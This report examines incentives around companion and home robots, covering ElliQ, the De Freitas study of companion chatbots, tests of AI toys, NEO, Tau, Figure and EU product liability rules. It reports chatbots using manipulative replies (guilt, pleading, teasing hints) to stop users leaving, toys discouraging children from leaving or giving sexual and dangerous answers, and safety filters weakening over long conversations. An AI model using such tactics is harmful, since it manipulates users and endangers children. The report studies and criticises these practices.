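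More use of a companion robot can mean that its owner is better off or worse off. Suppose Lucinda talks to ElliQ thirty times a day. If her daughter moves back to the neighbourhood and starts visiting every afternoon, Lucinda might be much less lonely and talk to it only ten times. If instead her closest friend dies, she might talk to it fifty times. A maker that judged ElliQ by daily interactions would count the first change as a failure and the second as a success.

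A maker judged by engagement also has little reason to help people depend on the robot less. ElliQ could suggest phoning a friend, but the user might then talk to the friend more and the robot less. Measuring whether ElliQ's users saw more or less of other people during the pilot would be more informative than counting how often they spoke to the robot.

### Could New York pay for less loneliness?

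A family can't tell whether its grandmother is less lonely because of the robot or because of the spring weather, but an agency with 800 robots to hand out can estimate their effect. It could give robots to a random half of the applicants now, ask the others to wait a year, and have both groups fill in the same loneliness questionnaire. The difference between the groups would estimate the benefit, and the agency could base part of the maker's fee on it.

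A common short questionnaire scores loneliness from 3 to 9. If people's scores vary with a standard deviation of two points, comparing two groups of 400 people measures the difference in their average scores to within about 0.3 points. Suppose the agency pays $1,000 per resident for each point of improvement and the true effect is half a point. The maker should get $500 per resident, but by chance alone the payment could easily range from about $220 to $780. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, incentives should be weaker when the measure is this noisy, so a fixed fee with a modest bonus would make more sense than payment by results alone.

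Random assignment would stop the maker from choosing people who were likely to improve anyway, as some addiction treatment providers did, but the robot could still influence the answers. ElliQ talks every day to the people whose replies would determine its maker's income, and it could remind them how much company it has been. Someone independent should therefore ask the questions, perhaps with the robot out of the room. If the contract rewarded only lower loneliness scores, the maker might also encourage residents to rely on ElliQ instead of neighbours and relatives. The agency could measure contact with other people too, or forbid some ways of keeping residents talking.

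New York already had a rough version of payment for benefit, since it agreed to a second year of the partnership after seeing the first year's data. This gives the maker a reason to produce good results, but only on the measures the agency looks at. If the agency looks at interactions, the maker has much the same incentive as it would under an engagement metric.

Even paying a maker exactly for the benefit its robot provides would not give it an incentive to protect residents if it closes, as Moxie's maker did, because it would earn nothing from them afterwards. An agency is large enough to ask for that protection. It could require the supplier to set aside a year's server costs with a third party, or to hand over the software if the company fails. People who live alone would need that year, since many received the robot because they had little other company.

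### Leaving a companion app

If a company profits from conversation, how its product responds when a user wants to stop is a test of the company's objective. De Freitas and colleagues studied that moment in companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or support. They did not test robots.

In three sets of conversations with software, people said goodbye, with a phrase such as "gtg", in between about 11% and 23% of conversations. The share rose as conversations got longer and exceeded half in some of the longest ones. A company can therefore detect when many of its keenest users are about to end a conversation.

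The researchers then looked at how six apps responded to a farewell. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies per app, and two members sorted them by hand into six kinds of manipulation, from making users feel they were leaving too soon to pretending to hold them back physically.

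| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Flourish is a well-being app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so its result is consistent with the idea that an app's business model affects how it treats people who are leaving. But one app is weak evidence, and the rates for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai range from 13.5% to 59% even though all three carried adverts.

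The companies may not have planned these replies either. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will behave like one. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. Whatever their origin, an engagement metric could preserve them, because a company can test two versions of its chatbot and keep the one with longer conversations without knowing why they are longer.

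To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

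| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
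| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint worked best, and people stayed out of curiosity rather than because they expected to enjoy themselves more. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint and those who received a plain goodbye gave almost the same rating for how enjoyable it would be to continue, around 57 out of 100. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

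Other people kept replying because they were annoyed or polite. Among a sample of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% replied politely. One participant reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". These messages would raise an engagement metric, although most of the senders were trying to leave.

Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that the tactics increased engagement up to 14-fold, measured by the number of messages. Hinting at one more thing to say made people stay about six times as long, which was only 82 seconds more. If one conversation in eight includes a farewell, the hint would lengthen the average conversation by about ten seconds, and perhaps by less once users learned that it never led to anything very interesting.

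The last column matters more for a company's incentives. A company that tracks only time in conversation gains from all five tactics. One that tracks retention has a reason to drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, which made people much more inclined to quit, but not the hint, because people who saw it were no more likely to want to leave than those who saw a neutral goodbye. People reported these intentions after reading a single message about an imaginary app, so months of real use might change them.

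De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that tactics people don't notice may be especially harmful, and suggested that regulators define which tactics are acceptable. Most American bills on companion chatbots instead require regular reminders that the user is talking to software. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in the same programme that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it does not change how they respond. A reminder would have done little for the participants who were polite to Jessie.

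A robot could use the same tactics physically, for example by following someone to the door or drooping when she reaches for the off switch. The app results may not carry over unchanged, but Jibo's owners reacted strongly to a head that turned towards them, and a physical appeal could well be harder to ignore than a line of text.

### Toys that object when a child leaves

The closest evidence on physical products comes from tests of talking toys. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four toys with built-in chatbots: Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; Robot MINI; Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok; and a teddy bear called Kumma. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that makers marketed them for children aged three to twelve. NYPIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (2025) reports that some of the toys acted dismayed when testers said they had to leave. Two of them at times discouraged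 testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a plush toy called Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that when a tester with an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, the toy sent several messages to win her back. Some such toys also limit free use to 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. A limit like that could protect a child, much as Moxie's sleepiness did. But a company that sells extra hours gains when a child wants more, whereas parents can't pay to keep Moxie awake.

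In Common Sense Media's poll, only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% explicitly did not, while 70% thought it very important that the toy help their child learn. Parents pay for the toy, but engagement metrics measure only the behaviour of the child who gets attached to it.

Common Sense Media also judged 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked Miko 3 for more places to jump from, its suggestions included a roof and a window. Testers deliberately raised subjects such as drugs and self-harm, so the percentage does not describe ordinary play. It is compatible with the 4% of parents who reported an inappropriate remark, because that figure is a share of families rather than replies, and a third of parents whose children used AI toys did not know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

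Makers have responded very differently. Ritvik Sharma, Miko's chief growth officer, said the company could not reproduce any of the behaviour and that the descriptions seemed "factually inaccurate", according to CCStartup. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Curio said that companies bear extra responsibility when they offer AI to children. Education Week also asked Miko and the maker of Bondu for comment, but neither replied.

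FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, made changes after PIRG found that the bear explained how to light matches and discussed sex in detail, in some cases in conversations lasting more than ten minutes (The National, 2025). A day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy briefly stopped selling the bear. By December 2025 Kumma was back on sale and no longer discussed either topic, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025).

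The Smart AI Bunny from Alilo, a Chinese company, has a worse record. PIRG recorded it discussing sexual kinks in December 2025. Alilo advertised the toy as using an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and was investigating. Alilo did not reply. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026 and the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, also gave sexually explicit answers, as well as a ten-point list of places to find knives. The difference between Kumma and the bunny suggests that bad publicity works much better when a supplier can cut the toymaker off.

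PIRG also found in 2026 that the safety filters of the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. Long conversations are therefore dangerous for a reason separate from attachment. When a toy keeps a child talking for an hour, the toymaker's usage figures rise while the filters protecting the child become less reliable.

In November 2026, child advocacy groups asked major retailers to stop selling AI toys (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). On 3 December, campaigners called on American states to ban the toys (Common Dreams, 2026, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*). The campaigners will have to persuade many parents, since 49% of those surveyed by Common Sense Media had bought such a toy or were considering it.

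## Home humanoids: what 1X, Figure and hourly cleaning services promise

A family can check a housework robot's results far more easily than New York could check whether ElliQ made people less lonely, because the family can see whether the laundry is folded. Makers of these robots could therefore promise measurable results, as some warehouse suppliers do.

The companies closest to the market have made quite different offers. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, takes orders to buy or rent its humanoid, NEO. Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco and charges by the hour. Figure AI has worked mainly in factories and wants to enter homes. Its former head of product safety has sued the company.

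### NEO's pre-order terms

In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a price of $20,000 for early buyers, with priority delivery in 2026. Households can instead subscribe for $499 a month, but 1X will ship those robots later. Fortune (2025) reported that the rental plan requires a six-month commitment, which comes to $2,994. A subscriber would have paid as much as a buyer after a little over 40 months.

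The first NEOs therefore go to people who pay in full. Like the maker of a $500 vacuum, 1X gets their money before anyone learns how durable the robot is, but it charges about forty times as much. The subscription gives 1X more reason to prevent breakdowns, since an annoyed subscriber can stop paying after six months.

Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (28 October 2025), a $200 deposit buys only a place on a waiting list. 1X does not commit to when it will invite a household to order, and it can cancel the pre-order at any time for any reason if it refunds the deposit. Once the invitation arrives, the household has 14 days to withdraw, after which 1X keeps the deposit whether or not the household buys a robot.

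The pre-order terms contain no promise about how well NEO will work. 1X describes its published specifications and performance data as "no more than a general illustration" and says they are not a warranty. It leaves the warranty to the order invitation or to the terms of sale that customers see when they purchase, so a household can't learn from the pre-order terms who pays if a knee fails in the second year. There is little risk in waiting for the warranty, provided the household reads it before the 14 days run out.

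In its pre-order terms, 1X also caps its total liability, including for negligence, at the amount of the deposit, "to the maximum extent legally permitted". The deposit is one ten-thousandth of the $2 million injury in the earlier example. But nobody has a robot at home under the pre-order terms alone, and the terms of sale could set a different limit. Whether any such limit would hold for an injury depends on product liability law, and 1X notes that some American states don't allow certain limits.

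The fairest comparison with business contracts would use NEO's terms of sale. Boston Dynamics lets a business end its lease of a Spot if a defect goes unrepaired for thirty days, and a household paying $499 a month for NEO would want at least the same right. But 1X might well offer no uptime guarantee, since suppliers of business robots often don't guarantee their hardware either.

1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, has the closest thing to a reliability figure. 1X rates the drives that move NEO's joints for 2 million cycles at normal load, or 100,000 at three times that load, and adds "1 day service replacement", which seems to mean it can replace a worn drive within a day. A joint that moved ten times a minute for four hours a day would reach 2 million cycles in about 27 months. A warehouse operator would ask for a service credit if the replacement took a week, but under NEO's pre-order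 terms the figure is only an illustration.

Buyers have had little chance to test these promises. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear whether any household had received one by early December.

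### The safety features 1X claims

Jang and colleagues call NEO the safest humanoid on earth, without comparing it with any other. The product page is more specific.

| Feature that 1X claims | Harm it could prevent | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A soft body made of a polymer lattice, under a knitted suit | Bruises when the robot bumps into someone | The robot weighs 66 pounds and could fall on a child |
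| Covered joints with no pinch points | Fingers caught in an elbow or knee | Fingers caught between the robot and a door |
| Light tendon drives that yield when someone pushes against them | Hard blows, or a person pinned to a wall | Whatever the robot is carrying, such as a knife or a hot pan |
| A head injury criterion below 250 | Serious head injuries from a blow | Depends on the speed and conditions of the test |
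| Submersible hands and a splash-proof body | Electrical faults at the sink | Scalding water that the robot spills |

The head injury criterion comes from car crash tests. For a blow with a steady acceleration, it is

HIC = t·a^2.5

where t is the duration in seconds and a is the acceleration of the head, in multiples of gravity. In a real blow the acceleration varies, so testers average it over the stretch of time that gives the highest result. A head that accelerates at 57 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores about 245, just under NEO's figure. American crash-test rules allow up to 700 for a dummy of an average man and 390 for one of a one-year-old. If 1X's figure covers the worst blow NEO can deliver, it is reassuring.

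The product page doesn't give the speed at which 1X measured the criterion. NEO walks at up to 1.4 metres per second, but its hands can move at 8 metres per second. If acceleration rises in proportion to speed and the blow lasts equally long, the criterion rises with speed to the power of 2.5, so the same hand would score about 78 times as high at its top speed as at walking pace. 1X may well have tested the hands at full speed, or may slow them down near people, but a buyer would need the test report to know.

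Better force control could improve both reliability and safety. According to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), NEO's newer hands can sense touch and control their force. The control that keeps a hand from crushing a wine glass could also limit its grip on a toddler's wrist. Because customers notice broken glasses, 1X has a commercial reason to develop this control even if it doesn't consider child safety.

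Other hazards depend on NEO's judgement, such as whether it leaves a bottle of bleach within a child's reach. 1X partly relies on owners to guard against these. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* quotes the company's advice that "users should remain attentive during operation", especially around children, vulnerable people and pets. But the article also notes that 1X's video shows people going out while NEO cleans. Jang and colleagues likewise invite owners to schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner space every day".

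An owner at the office can't be attentive. By Priest's reasoning, 1X should be responsible when the house is empty. The warning makes more sense for chores that NEO does while the family is home, but heeding it takes up some of the time the robot was supposed to save.

### When an operator finishes the job

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, lets NEO do chores that its software can't. According to the product page, NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy. Jang and colleagues say it can, for example, open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner schedules a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert. The Expert guides the robot through the chore, and 1X expects NEO to learn from it. Fortune says more bluntly that a remote operator carries out the chores.

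The owner comes home to folded laundry either way, so a success rate can hide how much of the work the robot did. If p is the share of tasks the robot completes alone, and q is the share of the remaining tasks that an operator manages to complete, then

success rate = p + (1 − p)·q

Suppose one robot completes 90 of 100 tasks alone and an operator finishes five of the other ten. Another robot completes 20 alone and an operator finishes 75 of the other 80. Both makers can truthfully advertise a 95% success rate.

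The difference affects the maker's finances and the household's privacy. If each task that needs an operator takes 20 minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, 100 tasks cost the maker $100 in labour with the more capable robot and $800 with the less capable one. A stranger sees into the home during ten of those tasks with the first robot and 80 with the second. If the internet connection fails, or the maker can no longer afford operators, the first robot still completes 90% of its tasks, while the second completes only 20%. Moxie's owners lost the whole robot when the servers closed, whereas a humanoid might still walk but no longer do the laundry.

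An operator can also prevent accidents, by noticing that the iron is still on or that a child has crawled behind the robot. So if a maker reports 10,000 hours without an injury and an operator watched throughout, that record is good evidence that the robots are safe with an operator, but much weaker evidence that they are safe alone. A maker that relied on that record after removing the operators would be repeating the Ariane mistake.

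Teleoperation has its own risks, such as a delay in the connection or a tired operator, but it is a good way to introduce an unfinished robot. The household gets its chores done, the maker gets examples the robot can learn from, and a person is watching the robot. Makers can avoid misleading success rates by publishing how many tasks robots complete without help, and how often and for how long operators intervene.

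### Tau's robots by the hour

Tau relies entirely on human operators and says so openly. It began cleaning homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, by invitation only. Its service terms include the sentence "A person is controlling it", quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, each robot has one trained operator, a background-checked employee who works in Tau's own building, and AI helps with balance and motor control.

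Tau charges $30 for an hour with one robot and $60 for an hour with two. The robots vacuum, clear clutter, take out rubbish and wipe surfaces, though Tau admits that they are slower and less capable than a human cleaner. Min (2026) reported in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* that Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes in about its first month and had a waiting list. The price was the same in early December, when Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that Tau usually sends two robots.

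Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted at the launch that such robots could do "anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house". He said robots still found it hard to pick objects up off the floor. The work in the 50 homes doesn't show whether he was right, because human operators did the hardest part and Tau has not published how clean the homes were afterwards.

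Tau avoids some dangers by refusing certain jobs. Its robots don't climb ladders, move heavy furniture, work outdoors or handle biohazards, medication or cash. They stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer agrees, and customers can put any other room or corner off limits. These limits put into practice Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to restrict the agent.

An adult must stay at home for the whole visit, and anyone present can stop it. Tau disables the robot's microphones to protect privacy, so the operator can speak to the family through the robot but can't hear a reply. The operator would not know if a child screamed outside the cameras' view. Tau therefore relies on an unpaid adult for part of its safety system.

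If someone stops a visit, the household loses its $30 unless Tau decides to give a refund. The Gadgeteer's account of the terms doesn't mention breakages. *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (Song, 2026) reports that Tau records every visit and that supervisors can look at the footage after a complaint. The footage should at least show whether the robot broke something, but Tau holds it and also decides on refunds.

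Gatsby, a competing start-up in San Francisco, has promised more. It charges $150 a visit and says its humanoid works without a live operator. It has also said it will replace items the robot damages, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. This promise gives the company a direct reason to make the robot gentle with crockery, though scratched floors or a damaged heirloom would be harder to put right.

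### Whether paying per visit works like an uptime contract

Charging per visit gives Tau some of the same incentives as an uptime contract. Like Rolls-Royce, Tau earns nothing from idle machines and presumably pays for their repairs, so it benefits if they last longer. The household can also stop paying after one bad hour, whereas someone who buys a NEO has already spent $20,000 by the time they find it disappointing.

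But an uptime contract also commits the supplier to being available, so an airline whose engine fails can hold the supplier to its obligations. If Tau's robot breaks down, Tau loses at most $60 and the kitchen stays dirty. The Gadgeteer's account includes no obligation to send another robot by the next day, and a household that relied on the service, for instance because of a disability, would want that guarantee.

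A waiting list weakens the discipline further, because Tau can replace a dissatisfied customer who leaves without losing revenue. Early customers may also be unusually forgiving. Tammie Siew, who tried the service, told Min that the robot's stumbling "almost makes it endearing", a little like watching a child. Tau also chooses its customers from applicants, so it can begin with homes that are easy to clean.

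Tau probably cleans homes mainly for the recordings rather than the fee, and uses them to train AI that might one day replace the robots' operators. The robots cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. At $30 an hour, a robot that made five one-hour visits a day would take 333 working days to earn that back, even if Tau paid nothing for operators, transport or repairs. Tau's terms describe recording as "why the service is priced the way it is". Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, a profile by one of Tau's investors, also presents each visit as a source of training data.

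A supplier that wants data can learn from a bad visit. If a robot drops three plates, Tau loses some goodwill but gains three examples of how plates slip, which should make later robots better. Withholding $30 therefore puts less pressure on Tau than it would on a company that depended on fees for its income.

Pricing also affects a company's incentive to work quickly. Tau charges for time, so it earns no more by rushing. Gatsby charges the same price for every apartment, so finishing sooner leaves time for more paid visits. Its first paid cleaning took about three hours, earning $50 an hour. At two hours, it would earn $75 an hour. As with home remodelling, this reward for speed could draw effort away from care. Gatsby's offer to replace damaged items gives it a reason to prevent breakages, but doesn't address harms such as frightening a cat.

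Unlike some uptime penalties, Tau's refund rule doesn't discourage the company from stopping the robot, because Tau doesn't automatically owe money when the operator or the family halts it. The family bears the cost instead, so a parent who is uneasy about how the robot is moving near the baby must decide whether to end a visit she has already paid for. The $30 is unlikely to sway many parents, but an automatic refund for the unused minutes would remove even that pressure. Limiting the refund to those minutes would prevent customers from abusing it by stopping every visit near the end.

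Paying per visit protects households best if the company fails. If Tau closes, a customer loses a cleaning appointment rather than a $20,000 machine. That protection could matter soon, because Tau can keep using its existing robots but may struggle to get more. It uses hardware from the Chinese maker Unitree, and PYMNTS reports that, the week Tau launched, American regulators barred new imports of Chinese humanoids over security flaws.

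Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, doesn't blur faces, and holds a permanent licence to use the footage even after the customer closes her account. Tau also acknowledges that deleting a video can't undo what a model has already learned from it. Households can cancel the cleaning at any time, but they can't fully take back the data they gave in exchange for the low price.

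### Companion features without an engagement target

None of these companies appears to have stated an engagement target. Jang and colleagues say NEO is meant to let people "spend more time on the things that matter", which, if anything, suggests judging it by the hours it saves. The product page and pre-order terms contain no goal for daily interactions or minutes of conversation. Anyone who claims that 1X pursues engagement is inferring it from the subscription and NEO's features.

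Those features give some grounds for the inference. NEO has a built-in language model and remembers past conversations. It can suggest dishes from the ingredients it sees on the counter and keep track of language lessons. 1X calls the voice interface Companion, and lighted "Emotive Ear Rings" show NEO's state, such as its battery level or whether it is paying attention. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control a smart home. It couldn't do physical chores, so a household would have to value it for much the same things as an Echo.

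The flat monthly fee also gives 1X a reason to prefer that customers talk to NEO rather than give it housework, at least while NEO needs operators. If an operator costs $30 an hour, the $499 fee covers less than 17 hours of help a month, or about half an hour a day. Conversation needs only computing power. A subscriber who chats with NEO every evening and rarely asks for a difficult chore could be far more profitable than one who wants the whole house cleaned.

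1X could respond by making NEO better at chores, which would reduce the need for operators and please customers. It could instead limit operator sessions and promote conversation with NEO. The price gives it a reason to do both, and there is no public evidence of which it will favour. 1X stresses chores in its published plans, and a family that pays $499 a month will probably cancel if the chores don't get done, even if they find the robot charming.

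### The lawsuit against Figure

In its November 2025 account of a deployment at BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure listed its targets for the factory work: a cycle time of 84 seconds, more than 99% of parts placed correctly in each shift, and no human interventions. These targets measure output and reliability, much like the ones a warehouse would put in a contract. Figure also introduced a new model in October 2025, Figure 03, which it presented as suitable for homes.

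Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. CNBC's report on the complaint sets out his main allegations:

- He warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.
- One robot had already malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.
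- Figure had him present a safety plan to two prospective investors, who went on to fund the company. Figure then "gutted" the plan in the same month that the funding round closed.
- Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct and best-documented complaints, and gave a vague change in business direction as the reason.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

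Gruendel's complaint gives only his side, and he is seeking damages. Even a verdict might not establish how dangerous the robots are, because the case is mainly about whether Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. That could be true even if he was mistaken about the hazard. Figure could also have had good engineering reasons to change the safety plan, such as a redesign that made parts of it unnecessary. The gash in the refrigerator is easier to check than the company's motives, but damage to an appliance in a test area doesn't show how often a robot would hit a person.

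If the allegations are true, an engagement metric is a poor explanation for what happened. Figure was not yet selling robots to households, so it had no large group of home users whose conversations it could count or subscriptions it could lose. It did have investors, who valued the company at $39 billion in the September 2025 funding round, about fifteen times its valuation in early 2024.

Small changes in valuations on that scale can easily exceed what customers pay. If 10,000 households rented a humanoid at NEO's price, they would pay about $60 million a year. A 1% change in a $39 billion valuation is worth $390 million, or more than six years of those fees. Executives who believed a safety programme would delay an impressive demonstration could therefore have a much stronger reason to cut the programme to protect the valuation than to improve any usage figure. Concern for valuation would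 also explain pressure on safety at companies that sell to factories, which the pursuit of engagement can't explain.

Investors don't always make safety a lower priority, however. By Gruendel's own account, the safety plan helped persuade two of them to invest. Investors also stand to lose a great deal if a robot kills someone and the company's valuation collapses. But once a company has the money, it has less reason to keep the promises that attracted it. An investor could guard against that by releasing part of the money only after independent tests, much as GXO made its order from Apptronik conditional.

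The fundraising explanation also fits several other home robots. Embodied had loyal customers but closed because it couldn't find an investor. Tau's cleaning fees make little sense without investors who value the data. 1X's refundable deposits bring in only $200 each, but a long waiting list is presumably useful to show to investors. These companies all depended, or probably depended, more on outside money than on customers' daily use of the robot.

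The evidence that fundraising weakens safety is still thin. It rests mainly on a contested lawsuit against one company and on the size of the sums involved. Internal records could provide a better test. If a company cut safety staff or postponed tests just before an investor demonstration or just after a funding round, that would point to fundraising as the cause. If it loosened a robot's safety settings after finding that protective stops made customers cancel, that would point to customer retention.

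The two explanations will be harder to tell apart once humanoids are in thousands of homes. Investors will then probably judge the makers by how many households keep paying, so a company could cut protective stops to improve retention, mainly to help it raise its next funding round.

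## The European Union's new product liability rules

A maker that loosens a robot's safety settings to keep customers or impress investors may have to pay the people the robot hurts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes that more likely. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Like the old rules, it can make a company pay even if the company was not careless.

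Robots that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules (Article 21). Two neighbours with the same model of vacuum could therefore have different rights for years.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive requires governments to pass laws, and an injured person generally can't use it directly against a company. All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and seven, including France, had taken first steps but not published a draft. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

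Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules apply there from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden is running late, as the bill that a parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

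At least four countries have adopted laws to implement the directive, and others may have done so since the summer. Courts in a country that misses the deadline will have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. A child hurt by a new robot in Spain could therefore have a weaker claim than one hurt by the same robot in Hungary.

### What an injured person has to prove

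Under Article 10(1), the claimant must prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Article 6 allows compensation only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. If a robot wipes a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, unless it can restore them from a backup for free.

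Neither an invasion of privacy nor a data leak is by itself grounds for a claim under these rules. The owners of the hacked Ecovacs vacuums could not have claimed merely because a stranger looked through the camera, though European data protection law gives a separate right to compensation.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the maker or an unusually demanding buyer expects. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes children's behavior and lapses in a user's concentration. A maker therefore can't count on avoiding liability by telling owners to stay attentive around its robot.

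The claimant has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible (Article 16). Her right normally ends ten years after the robot reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear (Article 17). If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative (Article 8). This helps claimants because many home robots come from China or the United States.

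### Updates and learned behaviour

Article 4(1) treats software as a product. A connected service, such as a voice assistant, counts as a component if one of the robot's functions depends on it and the maker controls it. A maker is not responsible for the family's internet connection, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection fails could still be defective. For example, a humanoid carrying a pan of boiling water would need to be able to put it down safely without a connection to a server.

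A maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the maker's control. Under Article 4(5), a maker that can send updates has control. A maker can also be liable for what a robot learns in the home. Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, and the recitals state that a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

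The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a maker that could fix a dangerous security flaw and doesn't may have to pay for an injury that results. Under this wording, announcing an end date for support might not end the maker's liability, because the maker may still be able to send the fix. This gives makers a reason to keep old robots secure even when their owners have stopped buying anything.

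### Evidence that only the maker has

When a robot's arm hits a child, the family may have video of the accident but can't see what last week's update changed. Article 9 lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the family shows that its claim is plausible. This might include test results, the robot's logs and complaints from other owners. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

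Article 10 also requires courts to presume a defect, or its role in causing the damage, in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | 10(2)(a) |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | 10(2)(b) |
| The robot obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | 10(2)(c) |
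| The robot is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Cause | 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, cause or both | 10(4) |

The last row matters most for robots that run on machine learning. A family does not have to explain how the robot's AI works, or even why the AI makes the case hard to prove. The family still has to show that its account is likely, and the maker can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence.

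### Three failures of one robot

Suppose a family in Munich buys a humanoid in 2027. It does housework and talks to the family's children, who are four and fourteen.

Suppose an update makes a home robot's arms faster. The next day, an arm swings out while the robot is unloading the dishwasher and breaks a four-year-old's wrist. The broken wrist is a personal injury, and the public is entitled to expect a household robot not to hit a child who walks past it. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because its own update introduced the fault. If the arm swung for no apparent reason, the court can presume a defect from the obvious malfunction. Because the injury is typical of such a blow, the court would also presume that the defect caused it.

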